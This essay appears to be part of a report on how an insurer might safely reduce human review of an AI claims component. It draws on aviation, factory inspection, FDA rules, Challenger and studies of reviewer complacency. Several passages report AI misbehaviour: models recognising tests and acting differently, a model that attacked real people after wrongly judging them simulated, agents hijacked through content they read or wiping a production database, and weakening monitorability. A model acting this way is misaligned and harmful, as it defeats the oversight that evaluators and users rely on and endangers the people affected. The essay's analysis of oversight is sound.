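Buying models from different companies also helps less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with three wrong options, chance would produce agreement a third of the time. Two models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did two highly accurate models from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

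*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same unlikely events would produce matching errors even in two perfect forecasters. Still, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) is probably right that counting providers can overstate how diverse a set of models is.

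This matters most when one model checks another. Suppose the insurer replaces its reviewers with a second model, and each model is wrong about one claim in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one claim in a million. If the second model is wrong about 30 percent of the claims that the first gets wrong, both will be wrong about 300 in a million. The safety calculation for the Trident's three autopilot channels depended on the same assumption of independence. The insurer can measure the overlap between its models' errors by running both on old claims whose correct answers it knows.

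### Models that recognize tests

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognized emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. Engineers programmed those cars to cheat, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that researchers have widely observed models recognizing tests, across a range of models and kinds of test.

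A model can recognize a test without changing what it does. Anthropic examined whether recognition affected behavior, using tools that read a model's internal activity and an AI judge that scored the results. The judge found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) cites these figures in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and complains that Anthropic hasn't said how much the choices changed or in which direction.

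A test can make an AI component look worse than it is, as well as better. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

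A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

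Results from real claims are better evidence for the insurer than test results, as long as the component can't detect which claims a person will review. If its instructions mention a reviewer, the insurer should delete that line while people are still checking the decisions, and see whether the decisions change. Test recognition is mainly a concern for components built on large general-purpose models. A program trained only to score X-rays is very unlikely to have learned to recognize a test.

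### The dispute over "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great change but remained under human control. They think AI does good or harm mainly when organizations put it to use, which happens slowly where mistakes would be serious. They argue that a system has to prove reliable in less critical jobs before anyone lets it make important decisions, and that one that took its orders too literally would fail in those jobs.

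Narayanan and Kapoor regard human approval of every action as an extreme form of control. In most settings, they expect it to turn into rubber-stamping or lose out to less safe competitors. They have more confidence in audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shutoffs.

Their best-known critics wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that arguments about what AI can't do will be irrelevant once the resulting models exist. *AI is not normal technology* objects more simply that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

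In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer the first objection by arguing that many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, in regulation and in how slowly institutions change, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself. They answer the second objection by saying they mean only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies can be sorted into normal and abnormal ones.

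The argument that AI has to succeed in less critical jobs first also relies on a track record, and it has the same weaknesses. A program that takes orders too literally would probably fail early, but one that behaves differently when it seems to be in a test might not. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and surround it with other safeguards. The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's tools found signs of test recognition inside Mythos 5.2. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

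The insurer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it is about AI as a whole. Electricity is a normal technology, but a badly wired toaster can still kill someone. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can reasonably let a well-tested program sort lung X-rays, and someone who considers AI as ordinary as electricity should still reject an untested claims component. The dispute does affect components built on general-purpose models, since faster progress means they are replaced more often and their records go out of date sooner. The two camps also agree on some practical advice, including that AI should not control critical systems autonomously (Kapoor and colleagues, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, 2025).

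### What can strengthen a clean record

Developers already combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and the limits of each. A company that buys a component can do something similar.

The insurer can test how well the component resists fraud by paying outsiders to attack it. Outsiders are usually better at this than staff, who tend to become less wary of a tool they use every day. A failed attack shows only that the outsiders didn't find a weakness in the time they had, so the insurer should ask how long they tried and whether they attacked the whole payment system or just the model.

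Bad claims may be too rare to show how well the component catches them, but the insurer can plant some. If one claim in 1,000 is bad, the insurer would have to wait for about 300,000 claims to see 300 bad ones. It could instead mix 300 known bad claims into a week's work. If the component rejects them all, the insurer can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that it misses fewer than 1 percent of claims of that kind. This result doesn't extend to kinds of fraud that nobody thought to plant. Invented claims may also look artificial enough for a model to recognize the test, so real past frauds with the names changed are better.

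A trial that compares the component with current practice measures the component and the staff together. The insurer could randomly send half its claims to the component alone and half to the component plus a reviewer, then have auditors check both groups. It would need about 1,100 claims per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2 and 4 percent, and about 235,000 per group to have the same chance of distinguishing one failure in 10,000 from two. Trials are therefore useful for comparing common errors but nearly useless for rare disasters. The Danish trial of pulse oximeters had the same problem.

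Understanding how a component works can expose faults that more data of the same kind would miss. The American company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis. Anyone who checked when each input became available could have spotted the problem.

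Such understanding of large neural networks is still partial. Researchers can sometimes detect a tendency they are looking for, but can't show that there are no others. A model's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence, as the invalid justifications from Mythos 5 show.

Restricting what the component can reach reduces how much other evidence is needed, though it doesn't show that the component works. Suppose the insurer lets the component approve only claims of up to $5,000 and sends the rest to staff. A failure then costs at most a tenth of the earlier average, so the break-even failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The clean record needed falls from 75,000 claims to 7,500, or from 150,000 to 15,000 with the correction for clients. A daily cap on total payments would also limit how much a gang could take before someone noticed. The insurer should have its outside attackers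 try to get around these limits too, since the model in AISI's July test was able to attempt an attack on real people.

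## Removing checks in steps

An insurer that trusts its claims component could stop every check on the same day. If losses then rose, it might not notice, and if it did, it would not know which check it had needed. Removing one check at a time takes longer, but the remaining checks show what happened after each removal.

### Which checks go first

The insurer tests each new version before release, a person reviews every approval, staff log complaints and known failures, and the payment system limits how much the component can pay out. The insurer should reduce human review first, because it costs the most and delays every customer. It can also do this gradually. If reviewers check only a random tenth of approvals, they will no longer stop most bad payments, but they can still estimate how common they are.

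Sampling and incident reporting should stay longest because they are cheap and find different failures. Customers will often complain when the component wrongly refuses a claim, but a customer who wrongly receives $50,000 will not, so the insurer needs a sample to find bad approvals. But a 1 percent sample misses 99 out of 100 isolated failures, and a call from a customer or a bank may be the only sign of an unusual one. If the insurer dropped both, it would also have no evidence for bringing a check back.

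The insurer should not raise the component's payment limit in the same month that it cuts back on reviews. If losses rose, either change could be the cause. The record from small claims is also weak evidence about large ones.

Some checks, such as an anesthetist's monitoring of each patient, should never be limited to a sample of cases, because a single missed failure can kill. But an organization can drop a check all at once if another competent body already performs it, as the NIH did with its reviews of gene therapy trials.

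### How twin-engine airliners got farther from land

In 1953 American regulators generally required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. Jet engines later proved much more reliable than piston engines, and in 1964 the regulators lifted the rule for aircraft with three engines but kept it for twins. In the early 1980s the head of the FAA, Lynn Helms, said it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twins fly long routes over water.

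The FAA nevertheless extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985, and that February TWA flew a Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris under the new rule. In 1988 the FAA allowed 180 minutes, at first only after a year of trouble-free flying at 120. It has since approved some aircraft for 330 minutes. The engines had to meet a stricter limit on shutdowns in flight at each stage:

| Longest flight to an airport on one engine | Highest shutdown rate | Chance that the second engine stops on the way |
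|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 hours | About 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 1 in 100,000 hours | About 1 in 18,000 |

The last column multiplies the shutdown rate by the length of the flight. Aircraft could fly almost three times as far from an airport, yet the risk after losing one engine did not rise. The calculation assumes that engines fail independently, but contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both engines could make both fail.

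Shutdowns are a good measure because they rarely hurt anyone and happen often enough to count. Fifty twin-engine planes flying ten hours a day accumulate 365,000 engine hours a year. At the 180-minute limit, they would have about seven shutdowns a year and almost certainly no crashes, so counting crashes would be of little use. The insurer can likewise track the component's small mistakes, such as wrong dates or amounts.

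Regulators approve the combination of aircraft and engine, then separately approve each airline's maintenance and crew training. They keep collecting figures on engine shutdowns. If the figures get worse, regulators can shorten the permitted distance or suspend the permission, for one airline or for every aircraft of that type. The option to shorten the distance is valuable because regulators will hesitate less to do that than to ground a fleet.

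The 60-minute rule probably lasted too long. Twin-engine Airbus aircraft had been crossing the North Atlantic since 1976 under a 90-minute rule that many other countries used. The 767 burned 7,000 pounds less fuel per hour than the three-engine aircraft TWA had flown on the same route, and TWA thought it worth spending $2.6 million per aircraft to qualify.

In 1990 Boeing persuaded the FAA that thorough testing could replace the year of experience, and its 777 entered American service with permission to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. European regulators still required a year at 120 minutes first. The 777 won approval for 330 minutes in 2011, so the American decision looks sound, but one aircraft's success doesn't show that testing can generally replace experience.

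### Switching rules in factories

Factories have long used fixed rules to decide how closely to inspect a supplier's goods. An inspector checks a random sample from each lot, a batch of items made under the same conditions, and accepts or rejects the whole lot. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) gives these rules for moving between levels of inspection:

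1. Start with normal inspection.
2. If inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row, switch to tightened inspection, which is harder to pass.
3. After five accepted lots in a row, go back from tightened to normal.
4. If the number of lots rejected under tightened inspection reaches five, stop until the supplier has corrected the cause.
5. Switch from normal to reduced inspection, with smaller samples, after ten accepted lots in a row. The samples from those lots must also contain few enough defects in total, and production must be steady.
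6. Go back from reduced to normal after a single rejected or borderline lot, or if production becomes irregular.

*Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces the current international standard back to this military one. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, the international version keeps the same structure but replaces the run of ten lots with a running score that must reach at least 30. *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (International Organization for Standardization, 2026) adds a step in which inspectors skip some lots, chosen at random, once the producer and the product have both qualified.

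Requiring ten passes in a row separates good suppliers from bad ones quite well. A supplier whose lots each have a 95 percent chance of passing has a 60 percent chance of passing ten in a row, compared with 3 percent for a supplier whose lots each have a 70 percent chance. A supplier that reaches reduced inspection and then slips to 70 percent will lose it within three or four lots on average, if the smaller samples are equally hard to pass.

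The ISO rules make tightening inspection automatic but leave the switch to reduced inspection to the discretion of a "responsible authority". This is the right arrangement because nobody has to persuade others before a check is restored.

The insurer could treat a day's claims as a lot, since ISO stated in the 1999 edition that its methods also apply to records and administrative procedures. But the Department of Defense limited its sampling plans to acceptable defect rates of 0.01 percent or higher. The insurer's break-even rate is exactly that, 1 in 10,000, so it is at the limit of these methods. The methods also assume a single, stable production process, so a new version of the component should start again at normal inspection. For critical faults, the 1999 edition allows the responsible authority to have every item inspected.

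### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Restarting after every update would be expensive for a maker that updates often. A law of December 2022 lets the FDA approve some future changes to a medical device when it approves the device. The maker files a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan have three parts. The first lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the software and test it, including the results each change must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and still recommends these three parts.

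If the maker follows the plan and the software passes, the update needs no new review. If the software fails because of the change, the maker should record the failure and leave the change out. The tests should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Otherwise small losses could add up. If the tests allowed each update to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower a program's accuracy from 95 to 85 percent without failing a test.

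The FDA illustrates the boundary with invented products:

| Product | Needs no new review if the plan covers it | Needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to cut false alarms while still detecting emergencies about as well | Advertising that the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin |
| Skin lesion software | Running on more phones whose cameras meet an agreed minimum | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
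| Feeding tube checker for X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Finding collapsed lungs as well |
| Ventilator settings adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but with a different way of establishing the right answer |

The monitor is an example of unintended capability drift. Its maker retrained the model to do its old job better and found that it could do a new one. The feeding tube example supports Harrison.ai's complaint that these plans don't help a maker prove a broad product. The plans speed up improvements to what a product already does, but a new finding still has to go through review, which seems sensible.

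The main weakness is that the maker runs the tests and the FDA doesn't review the results before the update reaches patients. The FDA partly makes up for this in its guidance by asking how the maker will monitor the updated device and whether it has a plan for going back to an earlier version. A maker that departs from its update plan generally breaks the law if it sells the device. Users also need to know which version they have. In June 2026 the FDA published an order on one type of radiology software with update plans. The order requires the labeling to include a version history, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* (2026).

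### Autonomy one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes rules for removing checks on AI agents in steps, separately for each skill. An agent might schedule appointments on its own while a person still approves every letter it writes. The agent starts by watching people work, then writes practice drafts, all of which a person reviews. Next it proposes real actions for approval, and finally it acts alone under monitoring. Weber and Taneja work for Pheo, a company with an interest in the idea.

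Promotion depends mainly on how often people correct the agent. The correction rate in the latest batch of outputs must be below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the organization has a validated way to score quality, enough outputs must also reach a minimum score. A person then has to record their approval. Demotion happens automatically if the correction rate rises too far or if new requests differ too much from those the agent has handled before.

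Because the formula requires improvement, an agent that needed no corrections in either batch could never be promoted. The fixed ceiling would be enough on its own. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention, and they recommend planting occasional test cases to find out. The problem gets worse once the agent acts alone, because people then step in only for exceptions. Demotion by correction rate would therefore work only if the organization kept sampling ordinary outputs.

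Weber and Taneja have tested only part of this. In a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, an AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.717 when the system only retrieved documents and 0.957 after the researchers added an expert's methods and style. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic and returned to 0.957 after a change of technique. With so few prompts and no margins of error, the difference between 0.930 and 0.957 could easily be chance. The pilot didn't test promotion or demotion, so the rules are a reasonable design, but there is no evidence that they work.

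Judging the component separately on each kind of claim would keep the insurer from trusting it with factory claims just because it had handled household claims well. But with ten equally common kinds, collecting a given number of results for each would take ten times as long as collecting that number overall. The insurer should therefore group kinds of claim that the component is likely to get wrong in the same ways.

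### A schedule for 10,000 claims a day

Suppose the insurer's component approves 10,000 claims a day, all of a similar kind. Each review still costs $2, a bad approval costs $50,000 on average, and reviewers catch 40 percent of bad approvals. The insurer could reduce its checking like this:

| | Full checking | 10 percent | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | Day 1 | Day 16 | Day 166 |
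| Reviews per day | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cost per day | $20,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Evidence needed to start | Good results on old claims, and an attack test by outsiders | 150,000 reviews with no failure caught, and 300 planted bad claims all rejected | 150,000 more reviews with no failure caught, a new set of planted claims all rejected, and no unexplained rise in complaints |
| Who signs | Head of claims | Heads of claims and risk | Heads of claims and risk |
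| Permission expires | After 60 days | After one year | After one year |

The insurer needs 150,000 reviews with no failures found to show that the failure rate is below break-even. That number allows for failures that reviewers miss and for claims that fail together. At this volume, the reviews take 15 days. But 15 days in June include no winter storms and give fraudsters little time to look for weaknesses. The 10 percent stage covers another five months for $300,000, the same cost as the first 15 days. It is also the first stage in which most approvals go out without a review.

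Even a good component will sometimes fail, so one caught failure should only extend the stage to about 235,000 reviews, and a second failure to about 315,000.

The head of claims benefits from cheaper reviews, so someone who is accountable for the losses should also sign the approval to reduce checks. Neither should work for the vendor. Each should see all the evidence in one place, which nobody at the FAA did with MCAS. The approval should state the version and kinds of claim it covers, the payment limit, and the events that would bring checks back.

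If nobody renews a permission before it expires, checking goes back up one level, so anyone who wants to continue with fewer checks has to justify it. Full checking also needs an expiry date, because it costs $20,000 a day, which is too much to keep spending by default. If the component hasn't qualified for the next stage after 60 days, the insurer should fix it, replace it or explain in writing why it needs longer.

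The insurer should also fix its review triggers before the first step:

- **A new version, new instructions or a new kind of claim** brings back full checking for the claims it affects. The exception is a change that the insurer planned in advance, with a test that the new version has passed.
- **Three failures caught in 150,000 reviews** at the 10 percent stage bring back full checking. If failures are independent, a component at the break-even rate has a 94 percent chance of setting this off, and one ten times better has a 2 percent chance.
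- **One failure caught** at the 1 percent stage brings back 10 percent checking. A component ten times better than break-even would set this off in about one year out of seven, which is a tolerable number of false alarms.
- **A credible report of fraud** brings back review of all similar claims the same day.
- **The loss of another safeguard**, such as the filter that rejects duplicate payments, brings back full checking until someone has measured how much the filter was catching.

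These triggers are useless if the reviewers have gone. If one person can review 200 claims a day, full checking takes 50 people and 10 percent checking takes five. The insurer could train other staff to help for a few weeks. If it can't find enough people, it should delay payments or lower the component's payment limit until it can.

Reducing checks to 1 percent may not be worthwhile. The first reduction saves $18,000 a day, but the second saves only another $1,800. A new fault that made one claim in 1,000 fail would cost $500,000 a day. The smaller sample would take about 25 days to reveal it, while the larger one would take two or three. Ten years of savings from the second reduction would not cover the losses from that delay. The insurer should reduce checks to 1 percent only if something else, such as a tight daily cap on payments, would limit losses until the fault was found.

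## How checking fades without a decision

The insurer's schedule works only if its reviewers check carefully. A company can keep paying for a check and still lose most of its value, because staff look less carefully or slowly accept more than they used to. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

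### The seals on Challenger's boosters

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The second ring was a backup for the first. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected no hot gas to touch either ring. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how that expectation gave way:

| When | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
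|---|---|---|
| 1977 | A pressure test opened the joint, when it should have closed | Kept the design, although a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, called that "unacceptable" |
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| 1982 | More tests showed that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
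| February 1984 | Gas damaged two rings on one flight | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone |
| April 1985 | Gas got past a first ring and eroded the second | Put a formal block on launches in July, then regularly waived it |

The original design of the space shuttle's booster joints allowed for no O-ring erosion. By 1984 engineers had a limit for erosion, with a margin of 0.005 inches, and they treated damage below the limit as expected. In Vaughan's account, engineers repeatedly found damage, formally acknowledged the risk, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. At each review, engineers judged new damage against what they had accepted at the last one, so the standard kept falling although nobody had proposed to lower it.

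The evidence looked less alarming at the time than it does now, as Vaughan explains in *System Effects*. A flight without damage often followed one with damage, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Later, damage became so common that it seemed to show the boosters were working as predicted. Hot gas reached an O-ring on two of the first nine flights and on 12 of the next 15.

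A safety test was probably one reason for the increase. NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, and the higher pressure seems to have blown holes in the putty that shielded the rings.

NASA also needed to meet its launch dates to secure its yearly funding from Congress, so it would halt flights for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a long study of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers were supposed to challenge the engineers' conclusions, but they relied on those engineers for information and mostly passed their conclusions on.

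The flight record did contain a warning about launching Challenger with its booster joints at 31°F. In the Commission's table, hot gas had reached the rings between booster segments on all four flights with joints colder than 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered.

The Commission mostly blamed managers, and concluded that NASA had played down the joint's problems in briefings. Vaughan thinks this misses the main point. She writes that "engineers and managers together" came to see the situation as normal (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*). Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that nobody was playing "Russian roulette"; even the waivers followed an official procedure.

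But following a procedure doesn't prove good faith, because people can use one to get around an awkward rule. A NASA official signed the 1983 waiver less than a week before a launch. Two other managers indicated to the Commission that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but the official denied this. Not everyone agreed that the joint was safe, either. Ray wrote memos objecting to it in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply. The night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's own engineers advised against flying in the cold.

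Vaughan's account still better explains why so many people went along. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 also supports it, since NASA had grown used to foam breaking off and striking the shuttle. NASA had changed managers and reporting rules after Challenger, but local safety offices still got their money from the programs they oversaw. But two accidents at one agency can't show how often accepted faults lead to disaster, and most organizations have accepted some faults that never do.

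### Rehberger's argument about language models

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, December 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger accuses companies that build on language models of the same habit. He starts from the principle that software should treat a model's output as untrusted and apply its own checks before acting on it, because models don't follow instructions consistently and attackers can hide instructions in what a model reads. He argues that companies skip these checks, find that things usually go well, and then drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Willison (2025), a programmer who endorsed the essay, wonders whether anyone will care before an attack does serious economic harm.

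Rehberger is right that a clean record is weak evidence about attackers. But he applies Vaughan's term to any gradual over-reliance on models, which is broader than what she described. People can rely on a model too much without breaking a rule, and they can drop a rule because they have learned it was unnecessary. To tell these cases apart, we need to know whether there was a rule, and whether the good experience is relevant to the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

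| Change in practice | Rule at stake | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stops double-checking a chatbot's dinner recipes | None, only general advice | Reasonable, because most mistakes are cheap and easy to spot |
| A developer lets an agent read project files without asking | A default setting that users may change | Reasonable, if the files contain no secrets |
| Reviewers approve payments unread | The company's own rule that someone must review them | Normalization of deviance |
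| A team skips a security check on an agent that reads outside e-mail, because earlier agents caused no trouble | The company's own rule that every agent needs the check | Normalization of deviance, because quiet months say little about attackers |

Some of Rehberger's examples don't fit Vaughan's pattern. Companies that sell agents while warning that attackers might hijack them are taking a risk openly, which may be unwise but differs from the quiet change at NASA. Rehberger also mentions agents that have formatted hard drives or wiped a production database. Those accidents are like the first damaged O-ring, and whether they become normalized depends on what the companies do next.

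A company can also have better evidence than a run of luck. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an automated check, instead of the user, approves or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an outside firm's test of 72 ways to hijack the agent through content it reads. The firm tried each one ten times, and none worked against three Claude models in auto mode. This is evidence about attackers, but weaker evidence than 720 failed attempts might suggest. If all ten tries of an attack tend to go the same way, the rule of three should use 72, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 4 percent. The firm had also developed the attacks against an older model, and a determined attacker would adapt them.

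### Why reviewers stop looking

Psychologists call the loss of attention "automation complacency". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. The review also found that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

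Monitoring gets worse as a machine improves, partly because the person watching has less to find. Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers checks 200 claims a day and catches 40 percent of the bad ones. If one claim in 1,000 is bad, she gets a bad one every five working days and catches one about every 12. If one in 10,000 is bad, she gets one every 50 days and catches one every 125, or about two a year, while any other work she has gives results much sooner.

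Moving some of her attention to that work is sensible because each claim is less likely to be bad. Complacency is hard to prove from a single miss, because someone who only occasionally checks a very reliable machine may be dividing her time well and still miss its one failure.

Telling her to concentrate doesn't give her more time or more bad claims to find. Having the right information in front of her may not be enough either. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which even professional pilots followed faulty prompts without cross-checking. Error rates were about 55 percent when the information needed to catch the mistake was available.

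### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide large-scale field evidence. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from a February 2026 Anthropic study. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

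Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an agent that runs without approvals gives its user more to interrupt. The number of interruptions also doesn't measure whether users stopped the right actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that some users may have been changing a default that never suited them. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

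Anthropic's figures from August are more worrying. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests, which alone proves little because most commands are harmless. But they rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they can be critical when they have a real choice to make. By June, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

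Anthropic also tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew it was a study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automatic check, blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would therefore have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

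The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode.

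Replacing the requests with auto mode was at least a deliberate decision, with published evidence. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A reviewer who can no longer do the work unaided will miss errors however hard she concentrates. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, but used it only on certain days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

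Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent among 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are others besides AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations they did, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

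Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, although such software raised detection rates by about eight percentage points in randomized trials. This suggests that the patients or the pace of work had changed as well. By a rough calculation, five of the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the fall. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start, as they would if those high rates had been partly luck. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change.

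*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) discusses a more reassuring Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues. Over three years and more than 4,700 matched cases, doctors' detection rate without the software did not fall, and those already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered a single center, and the research team included developers of the software.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the software. It suggests that the software may distract them with trivial growths. But cancers are harder to overlook than tiny adenomas, so the group without the software may simply have had sicker patients. A hospital that uses such software should measure how its own doctors do without it, because nobody can yet say which study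 its results will resemble.

### Keeping a check real

Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether a check still works. The insurer could add an average of one known bad claim to each reviewer's 200 a day, varying the number so that nobody stops looking after finding one. Fifty reviewers would see about 100 planted claims in two days. If they caught 40 of 100, the true catch rate would probably be between 30 and 50 percent. At $2 a review, this would add $100 a day to the $20,000 the insurer already spends. The payment system would also have to stop any planted claim that a reviewer approves.

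Reviewers would then see a bad claim about once a day instead of once every 50 days, which should help keep them alert. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show that this would work, because it measured attention but didn't test ways to improve it.

The override rate, meaning the share of outputs that reviewers reject, is easy to record but also easy to misread. A rate of 3 percent could be right if 3 percent of outputs are bad, but it is too low if 10 percent are. The insurer therefore needs to compare the rate with the results of an independent audit. Suppose reviewers reject five claims in 10,000, and auditors find another 20 bad ones among those the reviewers approved. The reviewers caught at most a fifth of the bad claims, since some of their five rejections may have been mistakes.

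There is less evidence for rotating reviewers. The fall from 17 to 5 percent during long sessions suggests that shorter turns would help, but Anthropic didn't test whether a break or a fresh reviewer restored attention. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been hastier to begin with. Another argument for rotation, from Challenger, is that a newcomer hasn't yet accepted the earlier exceptions. But the newcomer would need to judge by the original rule and see the evidence firsthand. NASA's safety panel was independent, but it inspected infrequently and heard only about problems that engineers already considered serious.

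Practice without the tool has better support from laboratory research. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that periodically returning control to people can prevent complacency. But after the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, and their detection rate on those examinations fell. If the software caused the decline, regular work without the software was not enough to prevent it.

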